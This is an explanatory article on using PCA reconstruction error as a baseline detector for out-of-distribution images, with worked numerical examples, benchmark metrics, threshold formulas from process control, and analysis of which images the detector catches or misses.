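# PCA Reconstruction Error as a Baseline for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Images, with Robust PCA Variants

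## What counts as an out-of-distribution image, and what is PCA?

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that come from a different source than the data used to build a system. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older statistical technique, describes a dataset by the few directions along which it varies most. One of the simplest out-of-distribution detectors for images fits PCA to a collection of familiar images, reconstructs each new image from the main directions alone, and flags the images it reconstructs poorly. Researchers use this detector mostly as a baseline that more elaborate methods should beat.

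An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the images used to fit the detector. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source, such as new classes of object, another kind of picture or another imaging device. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, notes that earlier work had never defined OOD formally and proposes a definition. Roughly, one distribution is OOD relative to another if nearly all of its probability falls in regions where the other has almost none. Photographs of cars, for example, are OOD relative to a dataset of animals. Real datasets are not always so clearly separated, and the benchmark had to drop 1,203 images from one OOD set because their content overlapped with the ID classes.

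### Why a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar image

A neural image classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each by the sum of all the exponentials. The largest probability is the classifier's "confidence". The probabilities of the known classes add up to one whatever the image shows, so none is left for "none of these". The exponential also exaggerates small differences between logits. If one of three logits rises from 2 to 4 while the others stay at 0, the top probability rises from 79% to 96%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attributed much of the high confidence on unfamiliar images to the exponential's rapid growth, and found that a network trained on handwritten digits gave random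 noise an average confidence of 91%.

The other cause is what the network learns. Training strengthens the features that distinguish the known classes, and an unrelated image may happen to contain one of those features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier that confidently labels an airplane as one of the two animals for this reason.

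Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. They proved that such a network's confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to real images, but the paper also tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The network's average confidence was 94.9% on new CIFAR-10 images, 76.4% on photographs of other objects, 80.0% on house numbers and 82.5% on noise. Confidence was lower on unfamiliar images, so it can serve as a crude detector, but it fell least on noise, which looks least like CIFAR-10.

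A detector adds two things to the classifier: a score S(x) for each image x, and a threshold λ. If S(x) reaches λ, the detector flags the image. Here a high score means the image is unfamiliar, though many papers use the opposite sign. Researchers usually set the threshold from ID images alone, so that the detector accepts, say, 95% of them, as *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) describes. At that setting, the detector wrongly flags one familiar image in twenty. For the PCA detector, the score is the reconstruction error, the size of whatever the main components fail to reproduce.

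### AUROC and FPR95

Nearly every comparison of detectors uses two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher score than a random ID image. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

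Suppose twenty ID images score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and four OOD images score 15.5, 18.5, 24 and 31. Of the 80 pairs of one OOD and one ID image, the OOD image has the higher score in 15 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 73, so the AUROC is 91%. A threshold just above 19 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images, but it also accepts the OOD images at 15.5 and 18.5. The detector therefore misses half of the OOD images at that threshold, an FPR95 of 50%, even though its AUROC is high.

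Papers also differ in how they define FPR95. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. In the example, the threshold must catch all four OOD images, which also flags five of the twenty ID images. Their FPR95 is therefore 25%, while the definition given above yields 50% from the same scores. Li and colleagues use the definition given above. They tested 14 networks with ImageNet, a large photograph collection, as ID, and scores computed from the logits had an average FPR95 of over 60%.

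Neither number reflects how rare OOD images are in practice. If one image in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images wrongly flags about fifty ID images for every OOD image.

### New content and new appearance

An image can differ from the training data in what it shows or in how it looks. A semantic shift introduces a new class, while a covariate shift changes the images' appearance but not their classes, for example by adding noise, replacing photographs with cartoons, or replacing handwritten characters with typed ones. Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted images as in-distribution (ID) because a blurry image of a dog still shows a dog, and a good classifier should recognise it.

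That is harder to defend in medicine. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark built around a classifier that uses one type of MRI brain scan to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. Scans from a scanner model held out of training change only the appearance, while scans with stroke lesions change the content. CT scans of the same people fit neither description well, because the diagnoses are unchanged but the technique is so different that the classifier would probably fail. The benchmark groups them with the changes in content. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that detecting a new scanner can be more useful than trying to make the classifier robust to it, because medical training data are often scarce.

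PCA on pixels uses no class labels, so both kinds of shift appear to it only as changes in pixel values. A different exposure setting can change those values more than a switch from cats to deer.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Near-OOD images closely resemble the ID images and far-OOD images hardly resemble them at all, but each benchmark sets its own boundary between the two. In the first version of the benchmark above, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD sets differ from the ID set only in content, while far-OOD sets also differ plainly in style. When CIFAR-10 is the ID set, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD. Both are subsets of the same older collection, so they share a style but show different things. SVHN (house numbers) and Textures (close-ups of surfaces) are far-OOD.

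The table lists the most common datasets. The CIFAR and MNIST sizes come from Hendrycks and Gimpel, the Tiny ImageNet size from *OpenOOD*, and the Textures size from *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023). The SVHN figure comes from *Uncertainty-Estimation with Normalized Logits for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), which resizes every image to 32 × 32 pixels. A pixel-based detector needs this step because all its inputs must have the same length.

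| Dataset | Content | Images | Relative to CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | ID |
| CIFAR-100 | Objects and animals, 100 classes | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | Near |
| Tiny ImageNet | Objects and animals, 200 classes | 10,000 test | Near |
| SVHN | House numbers | 26,032 | Far |
| Textures | Surfaces, 47 categories | 5,640 | Far |
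| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 60,000 training, 10,000 test | Far |

Near-OOD images remain harder to detect than far-OOD images in recent work. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a large model trained on images with their captions. With CIFAR-10 as ID, it reaches an AUROC of 100% against MNIST (far) and 91.81% against CIFAR-100 (near), where its FPR95 is still 37.26%.

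Near OOD sets are not always harder to detect than far ones. When Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-100 as the ID set and used low confidence as the score, the AUROC was 80.27% on the near sets and 77.76% on the far ones. For ImageNet, the near sets are harder partly because of how they were chosen. Its 1,000 classes are too varied to sort by meaning, so the benchmark sorted the OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) instead measures nearness by the probability that classifiers mistake the OOD images for an ID class, and has to label some pairs of datasets both near and far.

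### PCA, step by step

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers in total. Listing these numbers in a fixed order gives a vector, so each image is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. PCA finds the directions in which a set of such points spreads out most. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) traces the method to papers by Pearson in 1901 and Hotelling in 1933.

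One first averages the n images, position by position, to get the mean image μ, and subtracts it from each of them. The centred images then give the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

For these images, the covariance matrix C is 3,072 × 3,072, with about 9.4 million entries. Each entry measures how much two of an image's 3,072 numbers rise and fall together across the dataset. The values of neighbouring pixels usually do vary together, so a few directions can describe much of an image.

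The directions are the eigenvectors of C, the vectors u that C only stretches, so Cu = λu. (This λ is an eigenvalue, not the threshold.) To see why, take any direction v of length one. The variance of the images along v is vᵀCv. Because C is symmetric, its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … can be chosen perpendicular to each other and of length one, so v is a mixture a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … whose squared weights add up to one. The variance along v is then λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + …, a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and it equals λ₁ when v is u₁. If the cloud of images is pictured as an ellipsoid, u₁ is its longest axis. By the same argument, u₂ has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to u₁, and so on. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, derives PCA along these lines.

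PCA with k components keeps u₁ to uₖ, whose span is the principal subspace, and discards the rest. It reduces each image x to k coordinates, zⱼ = uⱼᵀ(x − μ), and reconstructs it as μ + z₁u₁ + … + zₖuₖ. The fraction of the variance kept is the sum of the first k eigenvalues divided by the sum of all of them. By Pythagoras, the squared length of a centred image is the squared length of the part kept plus the squared length of the part lost, which is the squared reconstruction error. The k directions that keep the most variance therefore also give the smallest average squared reconstruction error over the images used for fitting.

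The whole calculation can be shown with two-pixel images. Suppose four grey images have pixel values (103, 101), (101, 103), (99, 97) and (97, 99). The mean image is (100, 100), and the covariance matrix has 5 on the diagonal and 3 off it, which gives eigenvalues of 8 and 2. The eigenvalue 8 belongs to the direction in which both pixels brighten together, and the eigenvalue 2 belongs to the direction in which one brightens as the other darkens. With k = 1, PCA keeps only overall brightness, which accounts for 80% of the variance, and reconstructs (103, 101) as (102, 102).

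### Network features in place of pixels

The PCA detector can also use a neural classifier's intermediate features instead of pixels. The features just before the final layer are called the penultimate features, and ResNet-18, a common small network, computes 512 of them for each image. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the PCA detector for these features with the same steps of computing the mean, covariance matrix, leading eigenvectors and reconstruction error. Earlier layers can also be used. They produce a grid of values for each channel, which Krumpl and colleagues average into one number.

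Unlike pixels, a classifier's features describe an image in terms that matter for the classes, but they miss differences the classifier has not learned to detect. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a score based on distance in feature space reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

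### Clean and contaminated fitting data

So far, the images used to fit PCA have all been in-distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) images have appeared only afterwards. Work on OOD detection nearly always assumes this clean setting. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that anomaly detection, a neighbouring field, often starts from unfiltered data that may already contain abnormal cases. The presence of such outliers in the fitting data is called contamination.

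It can also happen by mistake. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured a below-chance AUROC of 32.6% for a detector on a benchmark of scanned documents. The supposedly OOD class, memos, had been used to train the network and fit the detector, so the detector ranked memos as more familiar than new ID documents. Removing the memos and retraining the network raised the AUROC to 91.1%. That correction changed two things at once, but in further tests on CIFAR images, the telltale pattern appeared in 18 of 20 cases where the fitting data included the supposedly OOD class, and in none of the 20 matched cases where it did not.

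A whole leaked class is an extreme case. A single stray image can be enough to distort PCA, because variance depends on squared distances. Adding a fifth image, (110, 90), to the four above moves the mean to (102, 98). The variance along the direction in which one pixel brightens as the other darkens rises from 2 to 33.6, while the variance in overall brightness is now 6.4, so the first component points toward the outlier. With k = 1, PCA now reconstructs the outlier perfectly but gets both pixels of each ordinary image wrong by two grey levels. A detector based on reconstruction error would therefore rank the outlier as the most normal of the five images. Robust PCA methods estimate the principal subspace so that outliers in the fitting data have little influence on it.

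## How does reconstruction error flag an unfamiliar image?

The detector fits PCA to ID images, then stores the mean image μ and a matrix U whose columns are the k leading eigenvectors, u₁ to uₖ. Scoring a new image x takes four steps in matrix form.

1. Centre: c = x − μ.
2. Project: z = Uᵀc.
3. Reconstruct: Uz = UUᵀc.
4. Measure the error: e(x) = ‖c − UUᵀc‖ = ‖(I − UUᵀ)(x − μ)‖.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the bars denote length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define the error as the square of this length, which they call the "residual energy" outside the subspace. Squaring doesn't change the ranking of the images, so AUROC and FPR95 stay the same and only the threshold changes.

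There is a shortcut for the last two steps. Because UᵀU = I, the part of the image that PCA keeps, UUᵀc, is exactly as long as z and perpendicular to the part it loses. The Pythagorean split of the squared length therefore becomes

e(x)² = ‖x − μ‖² − (z₁² + … + zₖ²).

The squared error is the sum of the squared coordinates along the directions PCA discarded. Its average over the fitting images therefore equals the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

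With this formula, the detector doesn't have to build the reconstruction. For a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 values and k = 100, the coordinates take 307,200 multiplications and the squared length another 3,072. In low-precision arithmetic, a small reconstruction error can be lost because the formula subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers. The detector stores 101 vectors and no longer needs the fitting images. Fitting takes far more computation, about 470 billion multiplications for the covariance matrix of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, but it happens once and takes a modern computer seconds or minutes.

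### Four images of four pixels

In a small example, each image is grey and has 2 × 2 pixels, listed in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. The mean of the ID images is 100 in every pixel. PCA keeps the directions for overall brightness, (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, and the difference between top and bottom, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2. It discards the directions for the difference between the diagonals, (1, −1, −1, 1)/2, and the difference between left and right, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2. The variances of ID images along these four directions are 900, 400, 13 and 12. The average squared error of an ID image is the sum of the two discarded variances, 13 + 12 = 25, so ID errors are typically about 5.

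| Image | z₁ | z₂ | Reconstruction | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (130, 130, 90, 90) | 20 | 40 | (130, 130, 90, 90) | 0 |
| (130, 70, 70, 130) | 0 | 0 | (100, 100, 100, 100) | 60 |
| (250, 250, 250, 250) | 300 | 0 | (250, 250, 250, 250) | 0 |
| (132, 128, 92, 88) | 20 | 40 | (130, 130, 90, 90) | 4 |

The first image is light above and dark below. After centring, it is (30, 30, −10, −10), with a squared length of 2,000. Its coordinates, 20 and 40, have the same squared length (20² + 40² = 2,000), so its reconstruction error is zero.

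The second image is a checkerboard. It has no overlap with either component, so both coordinates are zero and the reconstruction is plain grey. Its whole squared length of 3,600 remains as error, which is twelve times the typical value, so the detector flags it. The coordinates alone would not show that the image is unusual, because the mean image, the most ordinary point in the subspace, has the same ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020) addresses the same problem in network features. It models where ID features lie inside the subspace, and also uses the reconstruction error because an OOD feature can project very close to the ID ones.

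The uniformly bright image shows the reverse failure. Its score distance would reveal that its brightness is ten standard deviations from the mean, but its reconstruction error is zero. A small error means only that some mixture of the components reproduces the image. Because the principal subspace extends without limit, that mixture may be far from the mixture for any ID image.

The last image differs from the first by two grey levels in each pixel. PCA removes the difference and returns the first image exactly. The error of 4 is below the typical ID value, so the detector accepts the image. If the difference were a faint but important scratch, the detector could not distinguish it from ordinary pixel noise.

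### Origins in face recognition and process control

In computer vision, the idea goes back to *Face Recognition Using Eigenfaces* (Turk and Pentland, 1991), which applied PCA to photographs of faces. Displayed as pictures, the eigenvectors look like ghostly faces, hence "eigenfaces". The paper called the principal subspace "face space", and the distance from face space is the reconstruction error. The system used this distance to decide whether an image showed a face at all, before comparing the image's coordinates with those of known people. An image could therefore be near face space and near a known person, near face space but unlike anyone known, or far from face space and so not a face. The coordinates of an image far from face space might still happen to match a known person's, as the checkerboard's match the mean image above, and most recognition systems of the time would have reported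 a false match.

They also used the distance to find faces in a larger picture. They computed it at every position to make a map, where a low value marks a likely face.

An image of 128 × 128 pixels has 16,384 values, so the covariance matrix has 268 million entries, too many to handle comfortably in 1991. But Turk and Pentland's training set had only 16 faces. If the centred images are the columns of a matrix A, the covariance matrix is AAᵀ (apart from a constant factor), while AᵀA is only 16 × 16. Multiplying both sides of AᵀAv = λv by A gives AAᵀ(Av) = λ(Av), so the eigenvectors of the small matrix give those of the large one. Turk and Pentland kept seven of these eigenvectors in many of their tests.

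The experiments tested recognition on over 2,500 pictures of 16 people. In the first, the system had to name someone for every picture, and it was right 96% of the time on average across changes in lighting, 85% across head orientations and 64% across head sizes. Neighbouring pixels still vary together in much the same way when the lighting changes, but a change in size moves every edge to different pixels, so a PCA detector that works on pixels is also sensitive to size. The first experiment set no limit on the distance from face space, and the second varied only the limit on the distance to a known person. Neither measured how reliably the distance from face space separates faces from other images. The paper's evidence for that consists of example pictures and a working head tracker.

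Factories have monitored PCA residuals since at least the 1970s. Jackson and Mudholkar (1979), in *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis*, proposed tests for the residuals of single observations and groups of observations for quality control. In such work, each observation is a list of sensor readings. Engineers call the squared reconstruction error the Q statistic or the squared prediction error, and they usually monitor it alongside Hotelling's T², the squared score distance. Tamura and Tsujita (2004), in *A Study on the Selection of Model Dimensions*, explain that a large Q means the readings no longer vary together as they do in normal operation, while a large T² means they have reached unusual values, possibly with their usual relations intact.

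Reconstruction error can flag images that a separate alarm on each sensor would miss. In the four-pixel example, a fainter checkerboard, (115, 85, 85, 115), has every pixel within one standard deviation (about 18 grey levels) of its mean, so no single pixel is unusual. Its reconstruction error is still 30, six times the typical value, because the combination of pixels is unusual.

Nomikos and MacGregor (1995), in *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes*, extended the approach to whole batches by treating all the sensor readings from a batch as one long observation. The approach is still in use. Yamanaka, Namba and colleagues (2024), in *A New Approach to Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, applied Q and T² to a Japanese wastewater plant and split each alarm into the contributions of individual sensors so that operators could see where to look. Engineers normally divide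 each sensor reading by its standard deviation before PCA because sensors measure in different units. For images, subtracting the mean is enough because pixels already share a scale.

### Setting the threshold

The simplest way to set a threshold is to fit PCA to one set of ID images, compute the errors of a held-out set from the same source, and choose one of those errors by rank. With 1,000 held-out images, a threshold at the 950th smallest error accepts 95% of them. It will flag about 5% of future ID images, though the exact share depends on which images were held out. The standard deviation of that share is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 held-out images and about 2 points with 100. Conformal methods adjust the rank slightly so that the false-alarm rate stays within a set limit on average.

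The fitting images cannot be used to set the threshold, because their errors are too small. PCA minimises the average squared error on these images, so the fitted subspace has a smaller error on them than the subspace that is best for the whole ID source, but a larger error on new ID images. The average error on the fitting images therefore tends to be lower than any subspace of the same dimension could achieve on new ones, and a threshold taken from it produces too many false alarms. For example, 101 images span at most 100 dimensions after centring, so PCA with k = 100 reconstructs all of them perfectly. The threshold would be zero, and the detector would flag practically every new image.

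Tamura and Tsujita measured a milder version of this in a simulated chemical plant with 16 sensors. They used the modelling data to set limits meant to give false alarms 5% of the time, then tested them on 10,000 new readings from normal operation. For several models with many components, the false alarm rate was about 40%. Raising the limit to two or three times its value brought the rate below 5%. This worked because the false alarms, though frequent, were small in magnitude, and they caution that the finding needs more study before anyone generalises from it.

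Jackson and Mudholkar avoid counting altogether and calculate the limit from the discarded eigenvalues. Let θ₁ be the sum of these eigenvalues, θ₂ the sum of their squares and θ₃ the sum of their cubes, and let h = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²). If the data are normally distributed, the squared error follows a skewed distribution with mean θ₁. Dividing it by θ₁ and raising the result to the power h removes most of the skew, which leaves something close to a normal distribution with mean 1 + θ₂h(h − 1)/θ₁² and standard deviation h√(2θ₂)/θ₁. The limit is a set number of standard deviations above that mean, converted back to the original scale:

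Q = θ₁ [1 + θ₂h(h − 1)/θ₁² + a·h√(2θ₂)/θ₁]^(1/h).

For a false alarm rate of 5%, a is 1.645. Yamanaka and colleagues use the same formula for their plant. In the four-pixel example, the discarded eigenvalues are 13 and 12, so θ₁ = 25, θ₂ = 313, θ₃ = 3,925 and h is about 0.33. The limit on the squared error is about 74, so the threshold on the error itself is 8.6. The checkerboard's error of 60 is far above this threshold, and the slightly altered image's error of 4 is well below it.

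The derivation assumes that the covariance matrix is known. The 1979 paper defends this as reasonable for many quality control applications, where a long record of normal production may be available. The assumption is less safe for images because the discarded eigenvalues are averages of squared errors on the fitting images, so they are too small for the reason just given. Pixel values also need not follow a normal distribution.

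SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure*, the manual for a process-monitoring tool, gives a simpler formula that needs only the mean m and variance s² of the squared errors. It treats the squared errors as following a chi-square distribution (that of a sum of squared normal variables) with 2m²/s² degrees of freedom, multiplied by s²/(2m). In the example, m is 25 and s² is 2θ₂ = 626, so the threshold on the error is 8.7, almost the same as before. Estimating m and s² from held-out images removes one of the two weaknesses. With thousands of held-out ID images, there is little reason to use either formula, because counting assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. The formulas are more useful when ID images are scarce.

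The PCA outlier detector in scikit-lego, a Python library, requires the user to set a threshold, as scikit-lego's *Source code for sklego.decomposition.pca_reconstruction* shows. Its score adds up the absolute differences between the image and its reconstruction instead of their squares, and by default divides by the sum of the image's values. The checkerboard gets 120/400 = 0.30 and the slightly altered image 8/440 = 0.018. Because of this division, a dark image scores higher than a bright one with the same absolute differences. Network features can be negative, so their sum can be too. The score is then negative, and the detector accepts the input however badly PCA reconstructs it. A threshold from a paper that uses the Euclidean error does not apply to this score.

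### Choosing the number of components

The usual rule is to choose a share of the variance, commonly 90%, 95% or 99%, and keep the fewest components that reach it. In the four-pixel example, brightness alone accounts for 67.9% of the variance, the first two directions for 98.1% and the first three for 99.1%, so a target of 90% or 95% gives k = 2 and a target of 99% gives k = 3. The next table compares k = 1, 2 and 3 on the faint checkerboard and the image that is light above and dark below. The thresholds come from the Jackson–Mudholkar formula.

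| k | Variance kept | Threshold | Error of (130, 130, 90, 90) | Error of (115, 85, 85, 115) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67.9% | 39.2 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 98.1% | 8.6 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 99.1% | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |

With k = 1, the ordinary difference between top and bottom counts as error, so the threshold has to rise to 39 and the detector misses the faint checkerboard. The image with the light top, two standard deviations from the mean in a direction where ID images vary a good deal, just exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm. With k = 3, the third component is the contrast between the diagonals, so PCA reconstructs both the faint and the strong checkerboard with zero error. This component explains one more percentage point of the variance, but including it leaves the detector unable to flag this kind of anomaly.

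The example is contrived, but the variance rule does depend only on how much ID images vary in each direction, not on where unfamiliar images differ from them. The same percentage can also leave very different numbers of directions for detecting errors. When Ndiour and colleagues kept 99.5% of the variance in three layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, PCA needed 29 of 512 dimensions in the layer nearest the output, 239 of 256 in a deeper one and 463 of 512 in the deepest. An unfamiliar image can produce an error along 483 directions in the first of these layers but only 17 in the second.

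A large k is even riskier when the fitting set is small. *AEGIS* (2026) fits PCA to the recorded movements of a laboratory robot, using only 26 normal runs. It reports that detection improved up to k = 15, which kept 97.7% of the variance, and then levelled off. Between k = 15 and k = 25, the threshold shrank by about twelve orders of magnitude because 26 centred runs span at most 25 dimensions. The errors of both normal and failed runs shrank to rounding noise.

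Another way to choose k is to plot the eigenvalues in descending order, which is called a scree plot, and stop where the curve flattens. Cross-validation instead adds components as long as they improve the reconstruction of held-out data. *Unsupervised machine learning for exploratory data analysis in imaging mass spectrometry*, a review of a field that relies heavily on PCA, reports that no straightforward solution exists. Tamura and Tsujita compared four rules on the same 16 sensors. Cross-validation chose 2 components, the scree plot 3, a minimum size for eigenvalues 5, and a target of 80% of the variance 8. They then simulated three sensor faults and calculated which k made the reconstruction error most sensitive to each. The best k was 4 for a constant offset in a flow sensor, 12 for a slow drift in a pressure sensor and 13 for random noise in another pressure sensor, none of which the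 four rules had chosen.

As the table shows, sensitivity is highest just before the component that resembles the fault enters the subspace, and drops sharply once it does. Tamura and Tsujita therefore divide the part of the fault that lies outside the subspace by the control limit, and choose the number of components, k, that makes this ratio largest. When a single model had to cover all the faults, their method gave 11 components. With that many, the flow sensor's offset was almost entirely inside the subspace, so they relied on T² to detect it.

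Their method needs examples of the fault, or at least its direction, so it loses one of PCA's main advantages, which is that it can be fitted to normal data alone. Work on images also gives up this advantage. *Proximally Sensitive Error for Anomaly Detection and Feature Learning* (2022) uses PCA to find damage such as a crushed capsule, and notes that the damage stands out more with fewer components. It suggests searching over k using examples of both normal and damaged objects. Ndiour and colleagues chose the retained variance using Tiny ImageNet as a stand-in for unfamiliar images, without using their test sets of house numbers and scenes. They report that settings from a coarse search carried over well to those test sets. A stand-in helps to the extent that it differs from the ID images in the same directions as the unfamiliar images the detector later receives, and nobody can check that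 in advance.

Tamura and Tsujita prefer to monitor models of every size at once when computing power allows. A PCA detector can do this with little extra computation. Adding component k lowers the squared error by exactly zₖ², so one set of coordinates gives the error for every k. But each k needs its own threshold, and a detector that flags an image whenever any threshold is exceeded will reject more than 5% of ID images unless all the thresholds are raised.

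## Which images from distant domains does it catch, and which does it miss?

A short formula gives the average squared error over a whole source of images. Let P = UUᵀ be the matrix that projects onto the principal subspace, so that e(x)² = ‖(I − P)(x − μ)‖². If the OOD images have mean μ_out and covariance matrix Σ_out, each centred image splits into two parts:

x − μ = (x − μ_out) + (μ_out − μ).

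The first part differs from image to image and averages to zero, while the second is the same for every image. When one expands the squared length, the cross term therefore averages to zero, which leaves

E[e(x)²] = tr[(I − P)Σ_out] + ‖(I − P)(μ_out − μ)‖².

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which here is the total variance of the OOD images along the directions PCA discarded. The second term is the squared distance between the two mean images along those directions. For ID images, the second term is zero and the first is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. A source therefore gets a large error if its images vary along directions where ID images hardly vary, or if its mean image differs from the ID mean along such a direction. Differences along the directions PCA kept do not affect the error.

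The table applies the formula to four sources in the four-pixel example.

| Source | Error from variation | Error from the mean | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID images | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Noise with variance 100 in every pixel | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| ID images with the top left pixel 20 levels brighter | 25 | 200 | 225 |
| ID images at half contrast | 6.25 | 0 | 6.25 |

The noise images have a lower total variance than the ID images (400 against 1,325), but their expected error is eight times as large. Their variance is spread evenly over all four directions, while almost all of the ID images' variance is in the two directions that PCA keeps. The half-contrast images have a lower expected error than the ID images.

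The AUROC depends on how much the two sets of errors overlap, so an average alone does not determine it. But if a source's average error is well below the ID average, its AUROC will usually be below 50%.

### Why the error mostly measures fine detail

In photographs, the directions with little variance are mostly fine patterns. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) applied PCA to about 50,000 images of objects, resized to 40 × 40 pixels. The first component, which separates dark images from bright ones, explained about 24% of the variance. The third contrasts the top of the image with the bottom, and the fifth the left with the right. The first five explained about 40%, and later components showed finer and finer patterns.

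According to *What Time Is It?* (2026), 217 of the 3,072 principal components hold 95% of the pixel variance of CIFAR-10. Variance can be less concentrated when images are represented in other ways. In the same paper, a neural network compressed face photographs into 4,096 numbers each, and it took more than half of the components to reach 95%.

There is a mathematical reason for the smooth patterns. If the covariance of two pixels depends only on their relative position, the eigenvectors are, apart from effects at the borders, regular waves of light and dark. The frequency of a wave is the number of times it repeats across the image. Low-frequency waves have the most variance because large areas of a photograph tend to have similar brightness. *Neural Image Compression* (2023) assumes that the components are roughly such waves and that their variance falls with frequency. It then shows that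 PCA with k components, fitted to images with K colour channels, keeps approximately the waves whose horizontal and vertical frequencies i and j satisfy

i² + j² ≤ k/(πK).

For CIFAR-10 with k = 217 and K = 3, the limit is 23, so PCA keeps waves that repeat up to about five times across the image, out of a possible sixteen. Stripes narrower than about three pixels disappear from the reconstruction and count as error. The true cut-off differs between brightness and colour. Because the three colour channels mostly brighten and darken together, PCA keeps finer detail in brightness.

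Noise stands out because it has the same variance in every direction. Let v be the average variance of a CIFAR-10 pixel value. With 217 components, the expected squared error of an ID image is 5% of 3,072v, or about 154v. Noise with variance s² in each value adds 2,855s², which doubles the expected squared error when s is 23% of a typical pixel's standard deviation. Text and busy textures also put more of their variance into the discarded directions than most photographs do, because they have many sharp edges.

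Image compressors show the same pattern. *Neural Image Compression* tested JPEG, JPEG2000 and two neural compressors on damaged photographs. It measured reconstruction quality in decibels, where a drop of 10 means ten times the squared error. Clean photographs scored about 28 to 42, depending on the compression rate. Photographs with shot noise, the grain seen in dim light, scored in the low 20s at the mildest level and never above 14 at the most severe, which means at least 25 times the squared error of clean photographs. Several of the compressors reconstructed photographs with frosted-glass blur better than clean ones. None of the four is PCA, but the paper's theory predicts the effect of noise for PCA too.

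*AEROBLADE* (2024) found a similar pattern in autoencoders, neural networks that compress an image to fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. For real photographs, the reconstruction error rose with the image's complexity, and areas of a single colour were easier to reconstruct than complex ones.

### Smooth images and reversed scores

An image with little fine detail has a small reconstruction error, whatever domain it comes from. Moving each pixel halfway towards the mean image halves both the image's contrast and its error. A photograph of a blank wall can therefore have a smaller error than most of the images used to fit the detector.

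*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports the best-known case of this kind. It studied deep generative models, neural networks that learn a probability density for images. An image's density under the model is called its likelihood, and a low likelihood should mark an unfamiliar image. But models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The paper's explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. Moving pixel values towards middle grey raised the likelihood of both datasets.

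Salehi and colleagues describe an experiment from *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) that used a far simpler model, a mixture of three Gaussian distributions fitted to the pixels of CIFAR-10 one colour channel at a time. The 2019 paper reports average precision, which is the share of flagged images that really are OOD, averaged over thresholds. A detector guessing at random would score the share of OOD images in the test.

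| OOD images | Preparation | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny ImageNet | Whole image shrunk | 99.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Small patch cut out | 96.8% |
| LSUN (rooms and other scenes) | Whole image shrunk | 99.8% |
| LSUN | Small patch cut out | 58.1% |

The result for LSUN depends almost entirely on how the images were prepared. Shrinking a whole scene to 32 × 32 pixels packs all its edges into a small picture, while a patch of that size cropped from the scene often shows only plain wall or floor. *Detecting semantic anomalies* reports that, on inspection, most of the patches were uniform in colour and texture. If the test used all 10,000 images from each set, chance is 50%, so a score of 58.1% is poor.

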